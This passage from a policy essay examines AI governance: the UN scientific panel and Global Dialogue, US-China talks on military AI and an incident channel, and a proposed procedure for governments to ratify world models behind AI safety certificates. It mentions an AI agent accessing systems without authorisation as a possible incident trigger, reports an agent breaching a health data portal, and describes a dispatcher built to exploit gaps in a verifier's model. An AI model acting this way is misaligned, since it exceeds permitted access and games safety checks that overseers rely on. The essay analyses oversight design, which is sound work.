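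They also warned that political interests are most likely to dilute findings where uncertainty is greatest, "such as assigning likelihoods to future scenarios". A world model consists largely of such likelihoods, including how often storms strike and how often operators react too late. On this reasoning, it is about the worst kind of text for governments to edit, yet they would have to agree on it. Splitting the work between two reports does not solve this, because the same number has to be scientifically sound and acceptable to B.

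### What the United Nations created

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The United Nations describes them as serving in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members after an open call for candidates, with no more than two from any one country or institution, and the General Assembly appointed them.

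Governments thus control who writes the report but do not approve its text. Each year the panel must write a policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary of the evidence and present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the panel is meant to supply a factual baseline, and the Dialogue is meant to give all 193 member states a place to discuss it.

Even this limited role led to a vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

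The panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months later. According to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian campaign group, its main warning is that AI's benefits will not be shared fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation. IISD highlights the report's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety (UN News, 2026).

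Guterres told governments at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know". This is a weaker claim than Pachauri's claim that governments own the IPCC's findings. A government that has received a report can't claim it didn't know, but it can still say the experts are wrong without contradicting anything it has signed. The difference may be modest for climate findings, given how lightly some governments have treated their own approval. It would be decisive for a certificate, because A already knows what B has received and needs to know whether B accepts it.

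The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, its purpose is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions on AI governance. The programme included government speeches and discussions among companies, researchers and campaigners. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic groups. So the Dialogue has a plenary and a scientific report, but no procedure for agreeing on the report's wording.

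The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may come a little closer to the IPCC's approval process. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs are to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. Governments would then be negotiating a text, but it would cover policy rather than how the world works.

The next table sets the Carnegie paper's recommendations beside what governments and scientists have built since.

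| Question | Recommendation in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the UN report? | Scientists and governments together | 40 independent experts |
| How often does it appear? | Every few years | Every year |
| What does it cover? | A broad range of risks and benefits | A broad range, in seven areas |
| Who writes the report on advanced AI? | Independent scientists | Independent scientists, under Bengio |
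| Who hosts that report? | A permanent international home | The British government |
| How do the two connect? | Some shared staff and advisers, without merging | Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa |

On the first question, the UN chose something close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that a purely scientific process under the UN would dilute the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The discussion doesn't seem to have been diluted, since the warning about safeguards is prominent in accounts of the report, though one preliminary report is limited evidence. The American vote is consistent with the fear about legitimacy, but a government that was leaving the IPCC at the time would probably have opposed an intergovernmental panel on AI as well.

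There are now two expert reports, written under overlapping leadership, but no report that governments have negotiated. Getting governments to agree on a technical text would require adding a negotiation step to one of these reports or starting a new process elsewhere.

One possible starting point is the network of national AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie paper considers as a host for the report on advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in November 2024, and its members have tested AI models together. The institutes' staff work for governments and understand the technical material, a rare combination. China did not join, so the network lacks one of the two countries most likely to want certificates from each other.

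### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China now have their own channel for discussing AI. Their officials met about it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed under the next American administration until September 2026, when AI came up in trade negotiations ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

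At the end of the visit the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries did not agree on what to call the dialogue. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), and its own statements still refer to artificial intelligence.

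The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, announced what sounded like its first substantive result. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions.

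The first version would cover a drone that picks a single target, and the second might not. Neither version settles whether an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in choosing them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is even broader and vaguer.

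As a model for ratification, the agreement that Bessent says Trump and Xi have reached is almost the reverse of the UN process. It has no agreed text, whereas the UN panel has produced a detailed text that no government has agreed to.

The incident channel may prove more instructive, because it cannot work until both sides have defined an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

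These definitions would sometimes give different answers. Australia said in 2026 that an agent built by OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese and the agent had only read some files, the United States would have had to report the breach under Triolo's definition but perhaps not under Chan's. Choosing between the definitions would be a small version of agreeing on a safety specification in a plenary. The two governments could practise on it at low risk, since a wrong threshold would lead to a missed or needless call rather than a false proof. Triolo notes that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need technical staff to run the channel.

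### Testing methods and trade politics

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This subject is closer to proofs of safety. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system.

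Exchanging methods does not commit either side to accepting the other's results. In the guaranteed-safe framework, the exchange concerns the verifier, mostly its lower levels, where engineers test a system instead of proving anything about it. But it would let engineers from both countries meet and question each other's assumptions. The seminars on seabed mining suggest that such meetings can build trust in a model written by one side's experts, although the delegates there were arguing about royalties and had no reason to hide what their own machines could do.

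American politics limits how far such talks could go. VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After Shenzhen he sounded more open, saying that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, The Epoch Times). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

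The dialogue also depends on the trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the first round in September, and that officials were preparing the second, set for 27 November, within the framework they use for trade. This has helped so far, because it put AI on the agenda of people who were already meeting. The talks also continued after the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the work on AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

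## Setting up and checking a plenary for world models

No one has published a proposal for a plenary on world models, so any design is only a suggestion based on the IPCC's rules, some ideas in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, and the known ways in which amendments can spoil a formal model. A bounded system, such as the cross-border dispatcher, is the easiest case to design for.

### Who takes part

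Any country in the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can belong to the IPCC. A plenary for the dispatcher could be equally open, or admit only A, B and the other countries on the same grid.

A small group seems better than open membership for the dispatcher, although outsiders often notice assumptions that insiders share. Ratification is meant to let particular governments rely on each other's certificates, which is a narrower purpose than that of a climate assessment. With eight governments, the chair could ask each one to say yes instead of treating silence as consent, and each could probably afford to send enough engineers. A country with no stake in the grid also couldn't hold up the model over an unrelated quarrel.

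Some parts of the model would be useful far beyond one grid, though. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining simpler models as modules of a larger one. A module on how often storms damage power lines could serve dozens of agreements, and a broad body could ratify it once. They also expect verifying each new system to cost much less once good specifications and methods exist, so the first agreement would probably be the most expensive.

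Some governments will also join late or leave. A latecomer could accept the current version and record its objections without reopening the text. A government that leaves should not be able to take its data with it, because B could then cancel the model by withdrawing its storm records. Members could agree at the start that the records they deposit will stay in use until the current version expires.

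### Who writes the draft

A's engineers know the dispatcher best, but A also gains most if the model leaves out anything unfavourable to A. The acid rain talks suggest a way round this. Independent modellers built RAINS, and governments used common methods to supply facts about their own countries. For the dispatcher, a neutral team could write the model's structure, and B would supply the failure rates for its own lines.

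The IPCC also appoints two to four review editors for each chapter, who cannot be among its authors. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantial comment, make sure an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain, and report in writing to the session. A plenary for world models would need review editors even more, since few delegates could judge for themselves whether the authors had dealt fairly with an objection to a failure rate.

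Confidential data would be harder to handle. IPCC authors who want to use a non-public source must send the staff a copy, and the co-chairs must show it to any reviewer who asks. B might refuse this, because its records of storm damage would also show A which lines are easiest to bring down. The review editors could instead read the records and confirm the rates to A. That would give A less assurance than seeing the records, but more than taking B's word.

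### Why not everything can go line by line

The average Summary for Policymakers (SPM) in the IPCC's fifth assessment had about 10,500 words, according to Mach and colleagues. If a session lasts five days, delegates approve about 2,100 words a day. A formal model with all its definitions and data tables might have 200,000 words, and delegates would need about 95 working days, or 19 weeks, to approve it at that rate.

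The true figure would probably be higher. Sessions overrun, and a seven-day session gets through only 1,500 words a day. At that rate, the total would be 133 days. IPCC authors also make many of the changes before the session starts. Delegates would have to go through a formal model more than once, because an amendment on day 80 can change what a clause approved on day 3 implies. They could save time by splitting into parallel groups, but a government with two engineers could not follow six groups at once.

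### Three layers

Governments could follow the IPCC's three levels of endorsement by approving a short specification in plain language, adopting a longer list of assumptions section by section, and accepting the formal model without debating its wording. The lengths in the table are guesses for the dispatcher.

| Text | Length | Endorsement | Time in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: the limits on blackouts, with definitions | 2,000 words | Approval, line by line | 1 day |
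| Assumptions: every fact the model uses about storms, equipment and people | 20,000 words, or about 40 pages | Adoption, section by section | 3 days |
| Formal model: equations, code and data tables | 200,000 words | Acceptance, after tests | 1 day |

Three days for the assumptions allows half an hour a page. Delegates at Interlaken got through the longer text of the Synthesis Report in just over three hours, but many had left by then. The five-day total is at the lower end of the five to seven working days expected for a Synthesis Report under the IPCC's rules.

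The specification needs more than the single ceiling of 1 in 10,000, which would let the dispatcher black out B's border province every winter. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which safety engineers use to state how often society will tolerate harm of each size. For the dispatcher, the yearly limits might be 1 in 100 for blackouts of more than 100,000 homes, 1 in 2,000 for more than 500,000 and 1 in 10,000 for more than a million. Blacking out a province of 600,000 homes every winter would then breach the first two limits.

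Delegates should also approve some worked cases with each definition. For example, they would decide whether a dispatcher cutting off three groups of 400,000 homes one after another counts as one blackout of 1.2 million homes or three smaller ones. Governments have approved tables of examples fairly quickly at the IPCC, so this might be easier than arguing over the word "blackout".

Each entry in the list of assumptions could give:

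- the value, the authors' range and the evidence for both
- which government or team supplied it
- whether it rules events out or lets them in, so that delegates know whether deleting it would make certificates harder or easier to obtain
- how far the blackout estimate moves when the value goes to either end of its range
- the date on which it expires

A few second-layer assumptions will matter far more than the rest, and these deserve line-by-line approval too. Staff could add to the line-by-line list any assumption that moves the yearly blackout probability by more than, say, a tenth of the ceiling. In the heatwave example, each of the three steps can move it by half the ceiling, so delegates would debate all three individually.

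IPCC governments accepted the chapter that gave a wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers without reviewing its text line by line. For a formal model, acceptance should depend on tests that each government's engineers can repeat.

### Making the plain text follow the model

After governments approve an SPM, IPCC authors bring the chapters into line with it. For a world model, the order has to be reversed, so that the prose is changed to fit the model. Delegates who want a different sentence would ask for a change to the formal clause, see how it affects the result, and then approve a sentence that describes the new clause.

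Staff can test whether a sentence describes its clause by translating in both directions. One engineer writes the sentence from the clause, and a second, who has not seen the clause, turns the sentence back into formal language. If the original and the new clause ever give different answers, the sentence is too loose. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar test for theories that AI systems infer from data, which favours those that someone can convert into natural language and back with little error.

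The reversed rule is risky because governments mostly understand the sentences rather than the formal clauses, and a clause may fail to capture what they meant. Mathematicians have already published computer-checked proofs of something other than the theorem in the accompanying paper. If the formal text always prevailed, a coding error could override what every government had approved. A reasonable compromise is to let the clause determine what a certificate proves, but to treat any mismatch with the approved sentence as an error and suspend the certificates that depend on the clause until engineers have rerun them.

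### Deciding, and recording dissent

A vote on each clause could produce a model that contradicts itself, so the plenary would need some kind of consensus. The IPCC usually resolves deadlock by deleting the passage, but this is dangerous in a world model if the passage describes a hazard. The plenary could instead adopt a rule that the draft value stays when governments deadlock, and any government that rejects it records its own value beside it. This would give the drafters a good deal of power, which is another reason for A not to write the draft.

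A recorded dissent would then have a technical effect. Call the common model M₀, and let M₁ to Mₖ be the versions that each of k dissenting governments prefers. For a blackout H and a dispatcher π, the verifier checks each version separately:

P_Mᵢ(H | π) < 1/10,000, for i = 0, 1, …, k.

The certificate lists the versions of the world model for which the bound holds. This fits the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a guarantee can refer to a set of world models instead of one. They also allow a probability distribution over models, but governments would then have to bargain over how much weight to give each government's view.

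Suppose an improved dispatcher has a yearly blackout probability of 0.00006 under the common model, and B thinks each of the three heatwave probabilities should be a quarter higher. Each objection alone raises the figure only to 0.000075, and the dispatcher passes, but all three together raise it to about 0.000117, and it fails. B believes all three, so it should record them as a single package. Packages also reduce the number of verifier runs. Ten governments with one package each require 11 runs, while testing every combination of ten separate objections would require 1,024.

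Instead of continuing to argue about heatwaves, A can now keep enough extra power stations in reserve on hot days for the dispatcher to pass under B's numbers too. This costs money, but it does not require the two governments to agree on the facts.

Parties may dissent too readily. IPCC governments avoid dissent because a footnote naming them is embarrassing, but B could use a dissent to make A's proof as hard as B liked, for example by insisting that both lines fail every winter. The IPCC's rules suggest a filter. They require lead authors to record minority views that are "scientifically or technically valid", and review editors could apply the same test and reject a dissent that came without evidence. Listing the surviving versions on the certificate also limits the damage, because C can still rely on a certificate that fails under B's package if C finds that package absurd.

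Dissent over the specification differs from dissent over rates, because a dispatcher can usually meet two limits by meeting the stricter one, whereas two rates for the same event contradict each other. If A wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 and B wants 1 in 100,000, the plenary can print both. Governments should still try hard to agree on a limit, because how much harm to tolerate is a political question that later evidence won't settle.

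### Before the gavel

In a plenary for a formal model, staff could run five checks on each amendment before the chair brings down the gavel:

1. Engineers write the amendment as a formal clause and translate it back, and the delegate who proposed it confirms the meaning.
2. Software looks for one complete set of probabilities that satisfies every clause in the model.
3. It checks that a list of reference years is still possible, such as one in which a storm brings down both lines.
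4. It runs several deliberately bad dispatchers through the verifier, and all of them must fail.
5. It recalculates the blackout estimate and shows the change from the previous version and from the first draft.

Finding a set of probabilities that satisfies every clause proves that the clauses do not contradict each other. This is better than searching for a contradiction and failing to find one, though it may be harder for some clauses. Checking against the reference years can reveal that a hazard has been deleted even when no clause of the specification mentions that hazard, which a test for empty requirements would miss. Testing the bad dispatchers is a useful extra check because a contradiction can let a verifier certify anything. If a dispatcher that ignores weather forecasts passes, something has gone wrong, even if the other checks found no problem.

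None of these checks catches several small cuts that are each defensible, so the authors also need a range for the total. In the heatwave example, if all values within the authors' ranges are equally likely and the errors are independent, the chance that the true blackout probability is as low as the amended one falls quickly:

| Version | Blackout estimate | Chance that the true value is this low |
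|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.0002 | 54% |
| After the first cut | 0.00015 | 17% |
| After the second cut | about 0.00011 | 1.7% |
| After the third cut | about 0.000084 | 0% |

If the authors could refuse any amendment that took this chance below 5 per cent, they would accept the first cut and refuse the second. The last row is zero because the three cuts together reach the lowest value the ranges allow. The percentages are valid only if the errors in the three numbers are independent, so the authors would have to state beforehand how their errors are related. If one pessimistic expert supplied all three numbers, they could easily all be too high, and a low total would be more plausible than the table shows.

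Full proofs would take too long to finish between amendments, so a plenary for world models could first make a provisional decision, as the IPCC does with the summary of a Synthesis Report. The final decision could follow about eight weeks later, the same time that IPCC governments have to study a Synthesis Report draft before the session. In the meantime, engineers would rerun everything, and delegates who had gone home early could still object. The second session could reopen only the clauses that had failed a check, because otherwise governments might treat the first session as a rehearsal.

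### Rebuilding and testing the whole model

During those eight weeks, a second team could rebuild the formal model from the specification and the list of assumptions, without seeing the first team's code. Engineers would then run the same dispatchers through both versions. If the results differ, either a team has made a mistake or the list is ambiguous, for instance about how to count homes without power. Delegates would learn about any ambiguity before approving the text, while it is still easy to settle.

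Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, two teams that each miss a given problem 1 time in 100 would both miss it 1 time in 10,000. But if both learned from the same textbooks and used the same AI system to write their code, they could both miss it almost 1 time in 100. A's engineers made a similar error when they assumed their power lines would fail independently. Teams from rival countries using different software would be more independent, and each rival government would have more reason to trust the outcome.

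Rebuilding the model does not show whether it matches the world, so the plenary could also test it against evidence the drafters have not seen. Before drafting starts, each government would give the secretariat a sealed list of past failures and near misses on its grid. When the model is ready, staff would open the lists and check what probability the model gives to each incident. If the model gives zero probability to something that has already happened, the drafters have left out a hazard. B's records of both lines coming down in one storm, for example, would reveal the flaw in A's assumption that the lines fail independently.

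Kept-back incidents could reveal that a model has left out a storm, but they are much worse at testing whether a number is slightly wrong. Suppose the model gives the reserve power station a 5 per cent chance of failing to start, and someone argues for 3.75 per cent. In 200 attempts, engineers would expect 10 failures under the first figure and 7 or 8 under the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would take about 1,200 attempts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, so the kept-back incidents could not reveal a cut of this size.

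A sealed incident can also be used only once, since the drafters of the next version will know about it. Governments would need to keep depositing new ones.

### Bargaining backwards

Showing delegates the effect of every amendment would also help any delegation that wanted to bargain for whichever amendments produce a particular result. Hiding the effect would not prevent this, because any delegation with a copy of the model and a few engineers could calculate it, and only small delegations would be left without it. If everyone sees the effect, other delegations can at least ask why three unrelated amendments bring the total just under the limit. The authors' range for the total also limits what this bargaining can gain, because a carefully chosen combination of cuts uses up the range as fast as a careless one.

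A stronger protection is to settle the method before anyone knows the numbers. For example, delegates would agree to count the years in which a storm brought down both lines of a pair, for every pair of lines of the same type in both countries, and divide the total by the number of pair-years. Staff would then apply this rule to the records. With 50 pairs, 40 years of records and two joint failures, the result is 2 in 2,000, or 1 in 1,000 a year. Nobody could ask for a lower number without challenging the rule or the records.

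Fixing the method in advance has weaknesses too. Governments can often guess which result a rule will favor. If both failures happened in the past 20 years, a rule that used only those years would give 1 in 500, and B, which keeps the records, would know this when it proposed the shorter period. A rule can also give an absurd answer, for instance if a flood destroyed ten years of records, and delegates would then be right to reopen it. And governments may refuse to commit to a rule before they know its result. In the seabed talks, delegates gave up extreme positions partly because they could see what their proposals would do.

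On balance, it seems best to settle the method first and then show everyone all the numbers. Delegates could reopen a rule only for a reason that would have counted just as much if the result had moved the other way. For example, they could reopen one because records were lost, but not because they disliked the total.

If A finishes its dispatcher before the plenary finishes the model, A knows exactly which result it needs and can bargain for it. If the model is finished first, A can design a dispatcher that exploits its gaps, as with the rotating cuts. The second problem seems easier to manage, because the kept-back incidents and the next version of the model can expose a gap, while a model shaped to fit one dispatcher may look normal. Kang and Kim's rule about fixing the formal system before choosing the statement also supports finishing the model first.

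### Versions and expiry

Even a good model goes out of date, so every certificate should name the version it relies on, and every clause should have its own expiry date. Clauses about storms might last ten years and clauses about equipment five. Clauses about what AI systems can do will expire much sooner, and the dispatcher's model needs at least one of these, on how well attackers can break into the grid's control systems.

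METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that a system completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and an update in November found some capabilities still growing exponentially. At that rate, time horizons would double six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase. If delegates began by assuming that no attacker's AI could do more than one day's skilled work unaided, systems might be able to do 64 working days, or about three months' work, by the time the delegates signed.

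The factor of 64 is very uncertain. METR (2026) notes that its first dataset, which covered 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate the factor over two years would be 11. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for uncertainty in human completion times changes doubling times by less than 10 per cent. Even a change of up to 10 per cent in either direction could put the factor anywhere from 44 to 102. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

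There is also a dispute about whether the trend applies outside tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's trend implies and are growing more slowly. METR's update gives him some support. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that progress is clearest where a computer can check success automatically. Breaking into a control system seems closer to these tasks, since an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The faster rate is therefore probably safer to plan for in that clause.

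Drafters can turn this into an expiry date. If a clause assumes attackers f times as capable as today's, and capability doubles every T months, the clause lasts T × log₂ f months. With f = 8 and a doubling time of four months, it lasts one year. For the clause to last a year after the two years of negotiation, drafters would have to start with f = 64 × 8 = 512, and probably no dispatcher could pass under that assumption.

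It would therefore make more sense to negotiate how to set the attacker clause and let staff update the value from a published measure every few months. Any such measure would be rough. METR's own report on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, about five months of progress at the current rate. In the version METR released in January, people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. B might also object to a number from an American organisation.

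A clause may also need review before it expires. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is inaccurate. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that storms bring down both lines once in 1,000 years, and allow a 1 per cent chance that the true rate is once in 20 years. If a storm brings down both lines in the first year, the probability of the higher rate should rise from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. That one event would justify an immediate review, although decades without one would give the governments very little evidence about the true rate.

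A grid cannot switch off its dispatcher without a replacement while governments review a clause. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a trustworthy backup system that can take over. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or move to a safe mode. For the dispatcher, the backup could be the grid's current control system.

The plenary also needs a rule for when a version expires before governments agree on a successor. A could stall to protect an outdated certificate if the old version continued, and B could stall to shut down A's dispatcher if every certificate lapsed at once. The IPCC's timetable dispute shows how well such tactics can work under consensus. One compromise would be to extend the old version for six months with the ceiling cut by half, and then switch to the backup. The lower ceiling would constrain A immediately, and B would soon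 lose any savings the dispatcher brought to its side of the border, so both would have some reason to settle.

### Correcting errors

The IPCC adopted a protocol for errors in 2011, the year after it admitted the glacier mistake. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat. If the authors agree that it is an error, they usually draft a correction. If they disagree, a small review group examines the passage, and if it can't settle the matter with the authors, an independent committee of at least three outside experts takes over. The rules allow two months to appoint each body and two months for its response, so a disputed case could take eight months. If the authors and the IPCC's officers still can't agree on how to correct an admitted error, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" to explain that the matter can't be resolved before the next assessment.

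AI time horizons double twice in eight months, and an unresolved error could invalidate a certificate. For a world model, the dispute procedure could work the way dissent does. While experts disagree about whether a failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, every certificate that uses the rate would have to hold for both values. In many cases it will, and the experts can then take as long as they need to settle the question.

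The protocol is also limited to errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New findings have to wait for the next report. That suits a scientific assessment, because readers can see from the date on the cover how old the evidence is. But a dispatcher keeps running, so a plenary would need a faster way to handle new evidence. Staff could rerun all existing certificates with the new value. If they all still passed, staff would publish the correction without calling a meeting. If one failed, its owner would have a fixed period to repair the dispatcher or find a new proof, and the backup would take over in the meantime if the risk was serious.

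### Warning signs

A government that has to judge a ratified model may not have been at the plenary, or may have sent only one tired engineer. It could still look for the warning signs in this table, though none of them proves that anything is wrong. Most would appear in a public record of the amendments and checks.

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Several small amendments bring the blackout estimate to just under the ceiling | Someone may have worked backwards from a result. Look at who proposed them and at the authors' range for the total |
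| A deliberately bad dispatcher passes | The clauses contradict each other, or a hazard has gone missing. Existing certificates are worthless until engineers find out which |
| The model gives zero probability to something in the sealed records | The drafters left out a hazard, and there may be others |
| Delegates cut a great deal of the draft, as in the IPCC's most bitter sessions | Governments may have deleted what they could not agree on. Check whether the deleted clauses were hazards |
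| A government wants to change a sentence but not the formal clause behind it | It may want room to interpret the sentence differently later |
| The two teams' models give different results | The list of assumptions is ambiguous, or one team has made a mistake |
| The two teams' models agree on everything at the first attempt | The list may be very clear, but the teams may also have shared code, software or an AI assistant |
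| No government records a dissent | Agreement may be genuine, or the smaller governments may not have had the engineers to object |
| Delegates settled many clauses after the session's planned end | Some governments had probably left, and others may have agreed because they were tired |
| A rule for calculating a number changed after the number was known | Ask whether the reason would have counted if the number had moved the other way |
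| Clauses keep expiring without a successor | Delay suits at least one member, and the model is drifting away from the world it describes |
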